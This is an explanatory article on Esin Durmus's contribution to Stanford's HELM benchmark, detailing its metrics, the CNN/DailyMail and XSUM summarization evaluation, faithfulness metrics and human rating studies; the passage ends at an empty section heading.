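# Esin Durmus's contribution to Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)

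## What HELM measured and which part was Durmus's

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. A language model is a system that takes in text (a prompt) and produces text (a completion). A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers use to score and compare such models. HELM put 30 models through the same tests and scored them on seven qualities, including accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes the benchmark's design and results. The paper has 50 authors, including Esin Durmus, who worked on a single task, the summarization of news articles.

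### Durmus's part in the project

Durmus was then a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's natural language processing group, where she worked with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Dan Jurafsky from May 2021 to February 2023. According to her website, she came to Stanford after a PhD at Cornell under Claire Cardie and left for the AI company Anthropic, where she is a research scientist. Much of her research up to then was on faithfulness, meaning whether an article supports everything in its summary. Her Stanford publication list includes several papers on the subject, some written with Faisal Ladhak, who later led HELM's summarization work.

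An appendix to the HELM paper lists who did what. According to her one-sentence entry, Durmus helped with the "design and analysis of the summarization scenarios", including the human evaluation, in which people rated the summaries. (In HELM, a scenario is a use case under test.) Ladhak led the design, implementation and analysis of those scenarios, as well as the human evaluation. Tianyi Zhang's entry is almost the same as Durmus's but adds implementation. Hashimoto helped supervise the analysis. Rishi Bommasani managed the summarization work and helped design it, among many other duties, and Percy Liang led the whole project.

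The title page names Liang, Bommasani and Tony Lee as lead authors and six more people as major contributors. Durmus appears after these two groups, in a list ordered alphabetically by first name, so her position in it doesn't indicate how much she did. Other people built the general metrics that HELM applied across its tasks: Ananya Kumar for calibration, Dimitris Tsipras for robustness, Dilara Soylu for the changes of wording that test fairness, Ryan Chi for bias, Lee for toxicity and Deepak Narayanan for efficiency.

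The appendix does not list which summarization decisions Ladhak, Zhang and Durmus each made, so individual choices, such as which datasets to use, can only be attributed to the group.

### Testing before HELM

In 2022, a company that released a language model usually chose its own tests for it. Liang and colleagues counted 405 datasets in the published results of more than 40 models. Before HELM, the 30 models they evaluated had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, even counting results from later papers by other groups. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM, had no evaluation datasets in common. For a few models, including Cohere's largest and Yandex's YaLM, the team knew of no public results.

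Scores on the same dataset were not always comparable. HellaSwag, for example, tests everyday reasoning by having a model pick the most likely continuation of a short passage. T5's published HellaSwag score came after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task itself, while the score for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from prompting alone. The difference between the two scores therefore reflected the procedures as well as the models.

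Bommasani and Liang announced HELM in *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They set three requirements for a holistic evaluation.

HELM aims for broad coverage and states what it leaves out. Since nobody can test every use of a general-purpose text system, HELM's designers listed possible tasks and desirable qualities before choosing which to test. They took the tasks from the subject tracks of a major language-processing conference and the qualities from the topics on which AI conferences invite papers. They kept the tasks that ordinary users meet directly and the qualities that a tester can measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone, which ruled out privacy and interpretability, for instance. Because the full lists are written down, readers can see what was left out. Stanford HAI listed some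 of the gaps at launch: languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together.

A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number for one quality. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy, and when they covered another quality, such as toxicity, they tended to use a separate dataset for it. HELM applies many metrics to each scenario, so readers can see when a model improves on one quality and gets worse on another on the same task.

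HELM tested every model on the same scenarios with the same kind of prompt, so the results can be compared directly. But these conditions suit some models better than others. T0++, for example, was meant for prompts with no worked examples (zero-shot prompting), but HELM gave it five, as it did every other model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores poorly under their conditions may do well under different ones.

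### From scenario to score

One of HELM's examples of how a test runs is a set of multiple-choice questions on anatomy. The scenario is the list of questions and their reference answers. One question asks for the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state. The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, which is marked as correct.

A general-purpose model needs some procedure that turns it into an answerer of anatomy questions, and HELM calls this procedure adaptation. In 2022 that meant few-shot prompting. The prompt opens with a line of instruction, continues with up to five solved questions, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model then produces one letter. HELM uses the same solved examples for every question in a run and repeats the run three times with different examples, because the choice of examples affects the score. (So does the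 layout of the prompt, sometimes by a great deal.)

The metrics come last, and one set of completions yields several numbers. For the anatomy questions, the paper's example results are 0.571 for the share of exactly correct answers, 0.551 for that share when the questions contain slips such as misspellings, 0.524 when they contain changes that test fairness, and 0.221 for calibration error.

ImageNet, the benchmark that shaped modern computer vision, gives each model a single score. GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks, gives each model one accuracy per task. HELM gives each model a matrix of scores, with a row for every scenario and a column for every quality. The extra columns show differences that a list of accuracies would miss. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate of the 30 models overall, had nearly the same accuracy on CivilComments (deciding whether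 an online comment is toxic) and RAFT (a mix of text-sorting tasks), at 66.8% and 66.7%. With the fairness changes, those figures fell to 46.3% and 40.0%. On HellaSwag, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 70.3%.

### The seven metrics

| Metric | What it measures in HELM | Measured on summarization? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the output matches the reference answer, by whatever score is usual for the task | Yes |
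| Calibration | Whether the probabilities a model attaches to its answers match how often it is right | No |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the input has typos, odd capitals and similar harmless changes | No |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the input changes dialect, or the gender or race of the people in it | No |
| Bias | How unevenly the output mentions social groups, or ties them to stereotyped terms such as occupations | Yes |
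| Toxicity | The share of outputs that an automatic classifier, Perspective API, rates as toxic | Yes |
| Efficiency | The energy, carbon and time that a model takes to train or run | Yes |

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, if a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, each with a probability of 0.7, about 700 of them are toxic. HELM sorts a model's answers by probability into ten groups of equal size, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

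Robustness is a worst-case score. HELM makes several altered copies of each test question and keeps the model's lowest mark among them:

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n test questions, yᵢ is its reference answer, each Tⱼ is a way of altering the question, and m is the ordinary accuracy score. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. The versions always include the unaltered question, so robustness can't exceed accuracy. The main fairness score is calculated the same way, but the alterations change dialect, gender and race instead of adding typos. Where a dataset records which group a text comes from or is about, HELM also compares accuracy between groups.

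HELM measures bias by counting words. If a model's outputs contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, compared with an even split of 1/2 each. The score is half the sum of the two differences, or 0.214. Zero means the groups appear equally often, and the worst possible score for two groups is 0.5. For race, HELM uses lists of surnames for three groups, so the worst possible score is two thirds.

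That last measure is unreliable when it counts only a few names. On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about the plots of books and films, 27 of the 30 models scored 0.667 for racial representation. This is the highest and worst possible score, and it means that every surname counted in a model's answers came from one group's list. Liang and colleagues note that the models seldom produced any of the listed words on this task.

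### Why accuracy was not enough

Newer systems have long since replaced the 2022 models in these results. The figures are still useful as evidence about measurement because they show what accuracy scores alone would not.

The starkest example of poor robustness was on NarrativeQA. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 72.6% on the ordinary questions but 38.9% with typos and similar changes. This drop of nearly half matters because real users do not reliably write clean text.

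The most accurate models on HellaSwag were poorly calibrated. Text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy, 81.5%, but its calibration error was 0.286, meaning its probabilities were off by almost 29 percentage points on average. Cohere's largest model was second with 81.1% and had an even higher calibration error, 0.341. Across all the models, higher accuracy on HellaSwag went with higher calibration error. On OpenBookQA, which also relies on common sense, the more accurate models were better calibrated, so a tester could not have corrected for miscalibration by assuming that accurate models are overconfident.

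A third case is BBQ, a question-answering dataset built to expose social prejudice. Each question offers two people from different social groups and the option "Unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text does not give the answer, so "Unknown" is correct and a model that picks a person is relying on some association. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model at 89.5%, followed by T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG v2 at 44.9%. These three were also the only models whose errors in ambiguous contexts tended to match social prejudices, while the other models' errors tended to go against them.

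The pattern is striking, but it comes from only three models, and the link between accuracy and bias was much less clear on questions that the text did answer. The BBQ results are a reason to measure bias separately from accuracy, but they don't show that making a model more accurate makes it more prejudiced.

However, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models over the whole benchmark. Part of the correlation arises because HELM measures robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered questions, and these scores cannot exceed the original accuracy. Still, a reader who wanted only a rough ranking of the models would have lost little by looking at accuracy alone.

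The case for the additional columns therefore rests on the exceptions, some of which were serious. On CivilComments, Meta's OPT (175B) was about equally accurate on comments that mention Black people (51.3%) and comments that mention White people (50.8%), both close to guessing. With typos and similar changes, accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people and 24.3% on those that mention White people. A website that used such a model to moderate comments would have treated the two groups very differently, which the accuracy scores on the unaltered comments did not show.

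### Scale and coverage

Of the 16 core scenarios, nine are for question answering, two for information retrieval, two for summarization, and one each for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous text classification. Another 26 scenarios, including BBQ, test particular skills and risks in more depth, such as reasoning, disinformation and copying copyrighted text.

The 30 models came from 12 organisations. Ten were open for anyone to download, 17 were available only through a company's paid interface, and three were closed models whose owners gave the team access. The team carried out 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and sent 17.4 million queries. Running the commercial models cost $38,001 at the prices of the time, which the companies covered with free credits. The open models took about 19,500 GPU hours. Stanford HAI called the project a year's work for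 a team of 50.

This raised the average share of core scenarios on which a model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%. The remaining results are missing because of technical problems. For example, five of the models did not return probabilities, which some scenarios require.

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missing pairs come from four multiple-choice scenarios, where a model only selects an answer and so writes nothing that could be biased or toxic. The other six come from summarization, where three metrics are missing for each of the two datasets. Liang and colleagues questioned whether those measurements would be valid. If a tester alters a news article, it is hard to say how the reference summary (the human-written standard) should change.

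Durmus worked on summarization, the task that HELM's general metrics covered least, with four of the seven applied. The summarization group also had its own measures of how faithful each summary was and how much of its wording was copied from the article, and it asked people to rate the summaries.

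## Automatic scores for summaries

In HELM's summarization scenarios, a model writes a short summary of a news article. An article has many good summaries, so a program can't mark one right or wrong as it would a multiple-choice answer. Liang and colleagues therefore used several partial scores: ROUGE-2 and BERTScore for overall quality, two metrics for faithfulness, and measures of how much each summary copies and shortens the article.

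### The two datasets

CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites with the bullet-point highlights published alongside them, which serve as the reference summaries. XSUM consists of BBC articles, with the first sentence of each used as the reference summary for the rest. CNN/DailyMail references average 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) for articles averaging 868, and XSUM references average 25 for articles averaging 567.

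The datasets also differ in how much of the article's wording their reference summaries copy. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that 12% of the words in CNN/DailyMail references do not appear in the article, compared with 39% in XSUM. For two-word sequences, the figures are 51% and 85%. Researchers therefore call CNN/DailyMail "extractive" and XSUM "abstractive", although the CNN/DailyMail references also contain a good deal of rewording.

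The HELM team chose CNN/DailyMail and XSUM because researchers had studied them more than any other datasets for faithfulness, a known weakness of neural summarizers. But a year earlier, in *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) had rejected both datasets for their own study of faithfulness. They thought the CNN/DailyMail references copied too much from the articles, and they cited an earlier finding that almost 77% of XSUM references contain information the article does not support. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets have critics, and that two collections of news articles cannot represent summarization in general.

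The HELM team took some care over the XSUM examples in its prompts. Other researchers had already used a classifier to remove unfaithful references from the dataset, which cut the training set from 204,000 articles to 23,000. The HELM team then checked articles by hand and drew its worked examples from the 50 it approved. For both datasets, the example articles had to be 50 to 150 tokens long so that the prompt would fit in a model's input. The team cut off the articles to be summarized at 512 tokens. The models therefore learned the task from much shorter articles than most of those they had to summarize.

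### What ROUGE-2 counts

ROUGE-2 is HELM's accuracy score for summarization. It counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the reference:

ROUGE-2 (F1) = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the summary + pairs in the reference)

One CNN/DailyMail article in the HELM paper is about the second anniversary of the Boston Marathon bombing. Its reference begins "Citizens gather to honor victims on One Boston Day" and ends "two years after the marathon bombings". That is 15 words, or 14 pairs. Here is how three invented summaries would score:

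| Summary | Pairs | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens honor victims on One Boston Day | 6 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Citizens mock victims on One Boston Day | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| People paid tribute to those hurt in the marathon attack | 9 | 1 | 0.09 |

Changing "honor" to "mock" reverses the meaning but removes only one matching pair. The third summary is a fair paraphrase, yet it scores less than a quarter as much as the false one because it shares only one pair with the reference, "the marathon".

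The same weakness appears in real summaries. Durmus, He and Diab compared ROUGE-2 scores with people's judgments of whether each summary sentence was faithful. On CNN/DailyMail the correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On XSUM they found no significant correlation. They concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness separately from how well a summary's content matches the reference.

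BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less. It compares numerical representations of words in context, so different words with similar meanings can count as a match. But a summary can be on the right topic and still be wrong. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, an article sentence says that the black poplar is among the UK's rarest native trees, while a model's sentence is about Northern Irish trees on a Welsh architecture trust's list of the year's best trees. BERTScore rated the two sentences 83% similar.

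### Measuring copying and length

HELM's measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, who introduced them in *Newsroom* (2018), a paper on a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries. They start by finding the fragments of a summary that also appear, word for word, in the article. *Multi-News* (2019), a later dataset paper, gives the formulas as follows, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of words in the article and the summary, and |f| is the number of words in a copied fragment f:

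Coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

Density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

Compression = |A| / |S|

Suppose the whole article is "Boston created the day to recognize acts of valor and to encourage kindness among neighbors" (15 words) and the summary is "Boston created it to encourage kindness" (six words). The copied fragments are "Boston created" (two words) and "to encourage kindness" (three words). Coverage, the share of the summary's words that come from the article, is 5/6, or 0.83. Density is (2² + 3²)/6, or 2.17. Compression is 15/6, or 2.5.

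Squaring the fragment lengths makes density sensitive to long copied passages. A six-word summary copied from the article in one piece has a coverage of 1 and a density of 6. If the six words are copied separately from different places, coverage is still 1 but density drops to 1.

### Checking a summary against its article

ROUGE-2 doesn't use the article, so it can detect an unsupported claim only if the reference happens to differ at that point. To measure faithfulness, HELM used two reference-free metrics, which score a summary against the article alone.

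One of them, SummaC, uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Such models had done poorly at checking summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced this to the models having been trained on pairs of sentences but given whole documents to judge. SummaC splits the article and the summary into sentences, scores the pairs, and combines the scores. On a collection of six datasets it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points above the previous best but still wrong about a quarter of the time. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

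HELM's other faithfulness metric, QAFactEval, turns the summary into questions and looks for the answers in the article. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) report an average improvement of 14% over earlier question-answering metrics on the SummaC collection. They also found that question-answering and inference metrics pick up partly different signals, which is a reason to use both, as HELM did.

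Durmus had helped to develop the question-answering approach. FEQA, which she built with He He and Mona Diab, works in three steps:

1. A program hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and a language model writes a question to which the hidden phrase is the answer.
2. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the article.
3. The program measures the word overlap between the two answers. The average over all the questions is the sentence's faithfulness score.

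For example, a football article reported that Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a match, but a model's summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid. FEQA generated the question of who could return along with Reid. The answer was Marney in the summary but Wallace in the article, which exposed the error.

To test FEQA, the researchers collected human judgments of sentences from five summarization systems, leaving out any sentences copied whole from the article. Annotators first decided whether each sentence made sense, and only then whether the article supported it. The share of sentences judged "faithful" depended heavily on the dataset. For a system called BertSum, it was 95% on CNN/DailyMail and 61% on XSUM. For an older system, PGC, it was 70% and 40%.

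FEQA's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with these judgments on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSUM. Measures of word overlap with the article reached at most 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and had no significant correlation on XSUM. FEQA was clearly better than the alternatives, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's judgments. When the researchers checked 100 of its questions by hand, the question-answering model had behaved correctly on 78. Some errors came from the scoring rule, which lowered the score when one answer was "Donald Trump" and the other was his name with his title. The researchers advised that people still do the final evaluation.

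### Faithfulness through copying

A summarizer can avoid unsupported claims by copying more from the source text. *Faithful or Extractive?* aimed to measure how much of an apparent gain in faithfulness comes from this copying.

The researchers used Gigaword, a dataset in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They split the training data into four groups according to how much the headlines copied, and trained a copy of the same model on each group. None of the four models had any special training in faithfulness. For each one, three annotators judged 200 outputs:

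| Training data | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Copying alone raised faithfulness by more than 17 points. Ladhak and colleagues argued that a new method should get credit only for its "effective faithfulness", meaning its advantage over a plain model that copies just as much. By that standard, some published improvements disappeared. Loss truncation, for example, raised faithfulness on Gigaword from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between rows of the table suggests that a plain model with that coverage would score about 87.8%.

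They also showed that the trade-off can be improved. Their system generated a headline from each of the four models, kept those that a classifier judged faithful, and picked the one that copied least. It reached 84.2% faithfulness with 64.6% coverage, so it was slightly more faithful than the ordinary model while copying much less.

Liang and colleagues cite both studies as their reason for measuring extractiveness in HELM, since systems that copy less tend to be less faithful. A reader can therefore check whether a model with a high faithfulness score is simply copying. But HELM reports the two scores separately and does not calculate effective faithfulness, so the reader has to adjust for copying.

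### Metrics that track copying

If copying usually makes a summary more faithful, an automatic metric can look accurate when it only detects copying. Such a metric could miss a model error described in the FEQA paper. An article reported that the world's oldest person had died and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. A model's summary used only words from the article but gave that date as the day she died.

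*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two leading faithfulness metrics for this problem. FactCC is a classifier trained on article sentences into which its developers had inserted errors. DAE checks each grammatical relationship in a summary against the article. The paper compared both metrics with human ratings of 16 summarization systems on CNN/DailyMail.

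FactCC's correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 and DAE's was 0.38. Both correlated much more strongly with density, the simple measure of copying, at 0.59 and 0.76 respectively. Density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, although computing it requires no understanding of the text.

The researchers then measured how often each metric correctly identified which of two systems people had rated as more faithful. They repeated the test within a group of systems that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that copied relatively little.

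| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The rebuilt FactCC, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all the systems, the metrics were right about 80% of the time, but within the strong group they were right less than half the time. The strong systems all copied to a similar degree, so a metric that relied on copying had little basis for telling them apart.

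The last two rows come from an attempt to fix the classifier. The researchers added a second component that tried to predict density from the classifier's internal representation of the text, and trained the classifier to make that prediction fail. The two versions differ only in this extra training, so the rise from 27.7% to 59.2% is good evidence that reliance on copying had caused much of the problem, although 59.2% is still not far above chance.

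Liang and colleagues justified HELM's two faithfulness metrics, SummaC and QAFactEval, by their high correlations with human scores. Durmus and colleagues had shown that a metric can have such a correlation and still fail to rank good systems. The HELM paper cites their study for the warning that some reference-free metrics may rely mostly on spurious correlations. The study did not test SummaC or QAFactEval, so it does not show that HELM's faithfulness scores are wrong. However, SummaC is the same kind of metric as FactCC and DAE, because all three check whether the summary follows from the article.

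### HELM's results

TNLG v2, the largest model in HELM, had the highest ROUGE-2 score on both datasets. On XSUM it scored 17.9 out of 100, followed by OPT (175B) with 15.6, and no other model scored above 14. Larger models generally did better.

These differences are small when counted in word pairs. If a summary and its reference have 20 word pairs each, TNLG v2's score of 17.9 means that they share about 3.6 pairs, and OPT's 15.6 means about 3.1, a difference of roughly half a pair per summary.

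Many models had trouble with length. On XSUM, OpenAI's small model ada had a compression of 1.65, so its summaries were about 60% as long as the articles. The next lowest compression was babbage's, at 6.12. Yet on CNN/DailyMail, ada was among the models that shortened articles the most. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that ada had not understood what the prompt required. They found few consistent patterns in copying, and better models did not reliably copy more or less than worse ones.

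Toxicity was very low, as expected for summaries of news reports. The highest rate on XSUM was 0.6%, from TNLG v2, the model with the best ROUGE-2 score. The bias results were harder to interpret because a summary mostly mentions whoever the article mentions. YaLM had the most uneven mentions of racial groups on CNN/DailyMail, with a score of 0.651, where the worst possible is 0.667 and the next highest was 0.399. It also had the most uneven mentions of men and women on that dataset, but was among the most even on XSUM. Liang and colleagues suggest that a better measure would separate the model's tendencies from those of the source.

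### Could the scores tell good models from better ones?

Liang and colleagues draw two seemingly conflicting conclusions about the automatic scores. In the detailed results, they observe that the models with the best ROUGE-2 scores were largely the ones that did best across HELM. But in their main findings, they report that automatic scores on these datasets largely failed to distinguish between models whose summaries differed in quality.

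A score can sort a wide range of models roughly and still be unreliable among the best. HELM's models ran from about 350 million parameters to 530 billion, and even a fairly imprecise score can place the largest above the smallest. FactCC and DAE followed the same pattern, putting about 80% of all pairs in the right order but fewer than 40% of those in the strong group.

There is some reason to doubt how the XSUM scores rank the leading models. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model in HELM overall, but it scored at least 3.9 points below TNLG v2 on ROUGE-2. It may have been weaker at summarizing, but ROUGE-2 measures resemblance to a particular reference, and a model that has seen only a few examples may write a good summary with a different length or style. The HELM team also thought the summaries were much better than their ROUGE scores suggested. In *Benchmarking Large Language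 Models for News Summarization*, a follow-up that Durmus co-wrote, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) attributed the problem partly to low-quality references. HELM's ROUGE-2 scores can therefore help identify weak summarizers, but they are a poor basis for choosing between leading models.

### Language models as judges

By 2026, evaluators commonly use a language model to grade summaries. They give the model an article, a summary and a list of criteria, and ask for a score. This avoids the worst failures of ROUGE-2, since a capable model treats "paid tribute to", but not "mock", as close in meaning to "honored". It also doesn't require a reference summary.

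However, a judge that sees no reference is still a reference-free metric, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that using any such metric is equivalent to using one text generator to evaluate another. The metric favours systems that resemble its underlying model, and it can give lower scores to better text, including text written by people. A developer can also search for the output that the metric scores highest, which raises the score without necessarily improving the summary. Deutsch and colleagues recommended using these metrics to diagnose how a model behaves, not to measure progress.

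Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto ran their experiments in 2022, before today's language-model judges, so the results show which kinds of error to look for but not how common those errors are now. The same tests would work on a language-model judge. An evaluator can check whether the judge's grades follow density more closely than they follow human ratings, and whether it can still rank systems correctly when all of them are good.

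## Human ratings of summaries

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the HELM team limited its human evaluations, including the one Durmus worked on, to six of the 30 models: OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-002, Anthropic-LM, Cohere's largest model, OPT (175B) and Tsinghua University's GLM. The team chose these six because they had the highest ROUGE-2 scores on CNN/DailyMail and XSUM when the rating work began. Some automatic results were not yet available, so people never rated TNLG v2, which ended up with the highest ROUGE-2 scores.

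In the November 2022 version of the paper, paid raters judged 13 sets of summaries, covering 100 articles from each dataset. The paper gives average scores but doesn't show how much the ratings varied. Summaries with higher ROUGE-2 scores tended to get lower ratings from people. The August 2023 journal version leaves out the summary ratings. Its only human evaluation is of disinformation, from a separate study that Benjamin Newman led and that was not Durmus's work.

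### The follow-up study

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* gives the fuller account. Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues released it in January 2023 and published it in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024. Zhang and Ladhak contributed equally, and Durmus is the third author.

The study's ten models are HELM's six plus four smaller ones from OpenAI. Like HELM, it uses 100 articles from each dataset and prompts with five short worked examples. It is unclear from the preprint whether any of the ratings came from HELM. Because the two studies share so many authors, models and methods, they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

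Zhang and colleagues tested all ten models with five examples and the six OpenAI models with none (zero-shot). For comparison, they included the datasets' own reference summaries and two specialist summarizers, Pegasus and BRIO, which their developers had fine-tuned on these datasets. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. Three people rated each summary. They judged whether it was faithful (yes or no) and scored its coherence and its relevance from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the zero-shot models and the main comparisons:

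| Source of the summaries | CNN/DM faithful | CNN/DM coherence | CNN/DM relevance | XSUM faithful | XSUM coherence | XSUM relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 29% | 1.92 | 1.84 | 26% | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 29% | 1.77 | 1.93 | 77% | 3.16 | 3.39 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (davinci) | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 | 80% | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 | 81% | 3.90 | 3.87 |
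| Instruction-tuned, 6.7 billion | 97% | 4.24 | 4.59 | 96% | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion (text-davinci-002) | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| text-davinci-002 with five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus (fine-tuned) | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |

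### Instruction tuning and size

Instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, mattered more than model size in the zero-shot tests. The smallest instruction-tuned model beat the ordinary GPT-3 on all six measures, although GPT-3 was 500 times larger.

GPT-3, which lacked this training, wrote a summary of an article about a £140,000 handbag that wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world. It then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", continuing the text plausibly instead of doing the task. Text-davinci-002 wrote an accurate summary with nothing added.

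Size still made some difference. Among the instruction-tuned models, going from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised faithfulness on XSUM from 81% to 96%, while going on to 175 billion changed little. (The researchers inferred these sizes from the models' names.)

The zero-shot comparison covers only OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained them. Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the improvement: better summaries in the training data, learning from people's preferences, and training on many different tasks. Their results show that OpenAI's training worked, but not which part of it was responsible.

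Five worked examples raised GPT-3's relevance score on CNN/DailyMail from 3.50 to 4.34, close to the 4.49 that text-davinci-002 received, also with five examples. HELM gave every model five examples, so its scores hid much of the difference between models that users would have noticed when they gave no examples.

The finding has not held for all newer models. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares 19 small models and reports that instruction tuning made little difference to their performance, except in the Llama 3.2 series. The untuned versions were often more factually consistent. The study does support the point about size, since its best small models matched 70-billion-parameter models.

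### How poor references distort the results

Raters judged only 37% of XSUM's reference summaries faithful, compared with 97% of text-davinci-002's zero-shot summaries. Each XSUM reference is the first sentence of a BBC article, and the model is given only the rest, so a detail that appears only in the first sentence counts as unsupported even if it is true. The CNN/DailyMail references began as bullet points, so they read badly as a paragraph. For example, the reference for the handbag article doesn't mention the maker, Hermes, until its last sentence.

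Suppose that a BBC article begins "Health minister Anna Reid has resigned over hospital closures" and then refers only to "Ms Reid" and "the dispute". The first sentence becomes the reference summary, and the model is given only the rest. A summary that sticks to that text can't include "Anna" or "hospital closures", so its ROUGE score is lower than if the model had guessed those details correctly. ROUGE therefore rewards guessing, which raters mark down as unfaithful.

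Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the raters' ranking of the systems with the ranking from ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-2 based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order. For faithfulness on XSUM, the two rankings tended to disagree, with a correlation of −0.27. The correlation was 0.71 for coherence on XSUM, where the references are reasonably good, and 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail. When the researchers replaced the XSUM references with summaries they commissioned from freelance writers, the correlation with faithfulness became positive.

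Bad references also do harm as examples in a prompt, because the model copies their habit of including unsupported details. With five XSUM examples, text-davinci-002's faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%, although its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are more faithful, its faithfulness fell by only one point. The example articles were equally short for both datasets, so length alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop on XSUM. Pegasus and BRIO, which were trained on XSUM's full training set, were even less faithful, at 57% and 58%. HELM had filtered its XSUM examples for faithfulness, which may have limited the damage in its own evaluation.

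Better references solve only part of the problem. In *References Matter* (2025), researchers in Munich and Utrecht took datasets with several human summaries of each document and scored models against one summary at a time. The ROUGE ranking of the models often changed with the choice of summary. The human summaries also scored poorly against each other, averaging about 28 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for a set of CNN/DailyMail articles. A low score against a single reference is therefore weak evidence that a summary is bad, even when the reference is good.

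### Human rankings and ROUGE-2 rankings

OPT (175B) had the second-highest ROUGE-2 score on XSUM of all 30 HELM models, and the highest of the six that people rated. When Zhang and colleagues collected ratings of summaries written from five-example prompts, OPT ranked fifth of the six for faithfulness (67%) and relevance (4.01), but second for coherence. Text-davinci-002 ranked first on all three, although its ROUGE-2 score was at least 1.6 points lower than OPT's. Several models below text-davinci-002 had nearly equal ratings, so OPT's exact rank means little, but the ratings don't support its ROUGE-2 lead over the other five.

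ROUGE-L and human rankings agreed better on CNN/DailyMail, except that fine-tuned summarizers consistently scored higher than general language models on ROUGE-L but not in human ratings. Among the general models, a lead of more than five ROUGE-L points usually meant better human ratings.

A separate team found the same conflict between human ratings and automatic metrics at about the same time. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had 120 people compare summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles. The summaries were written by text-davinci-002, BRIO and T0, a model trained on many tasks. Participants strongly preferred those by text-davinci-002, although it scored about seven ROUGE-L points lower on standard datasets than the best earlier models. The articles were from 2022, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. Goyal and colleagues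 found that reference-free metrics failed too, including question-answering metrics like those Durmus had helped develop.

### Language models against freelance writers

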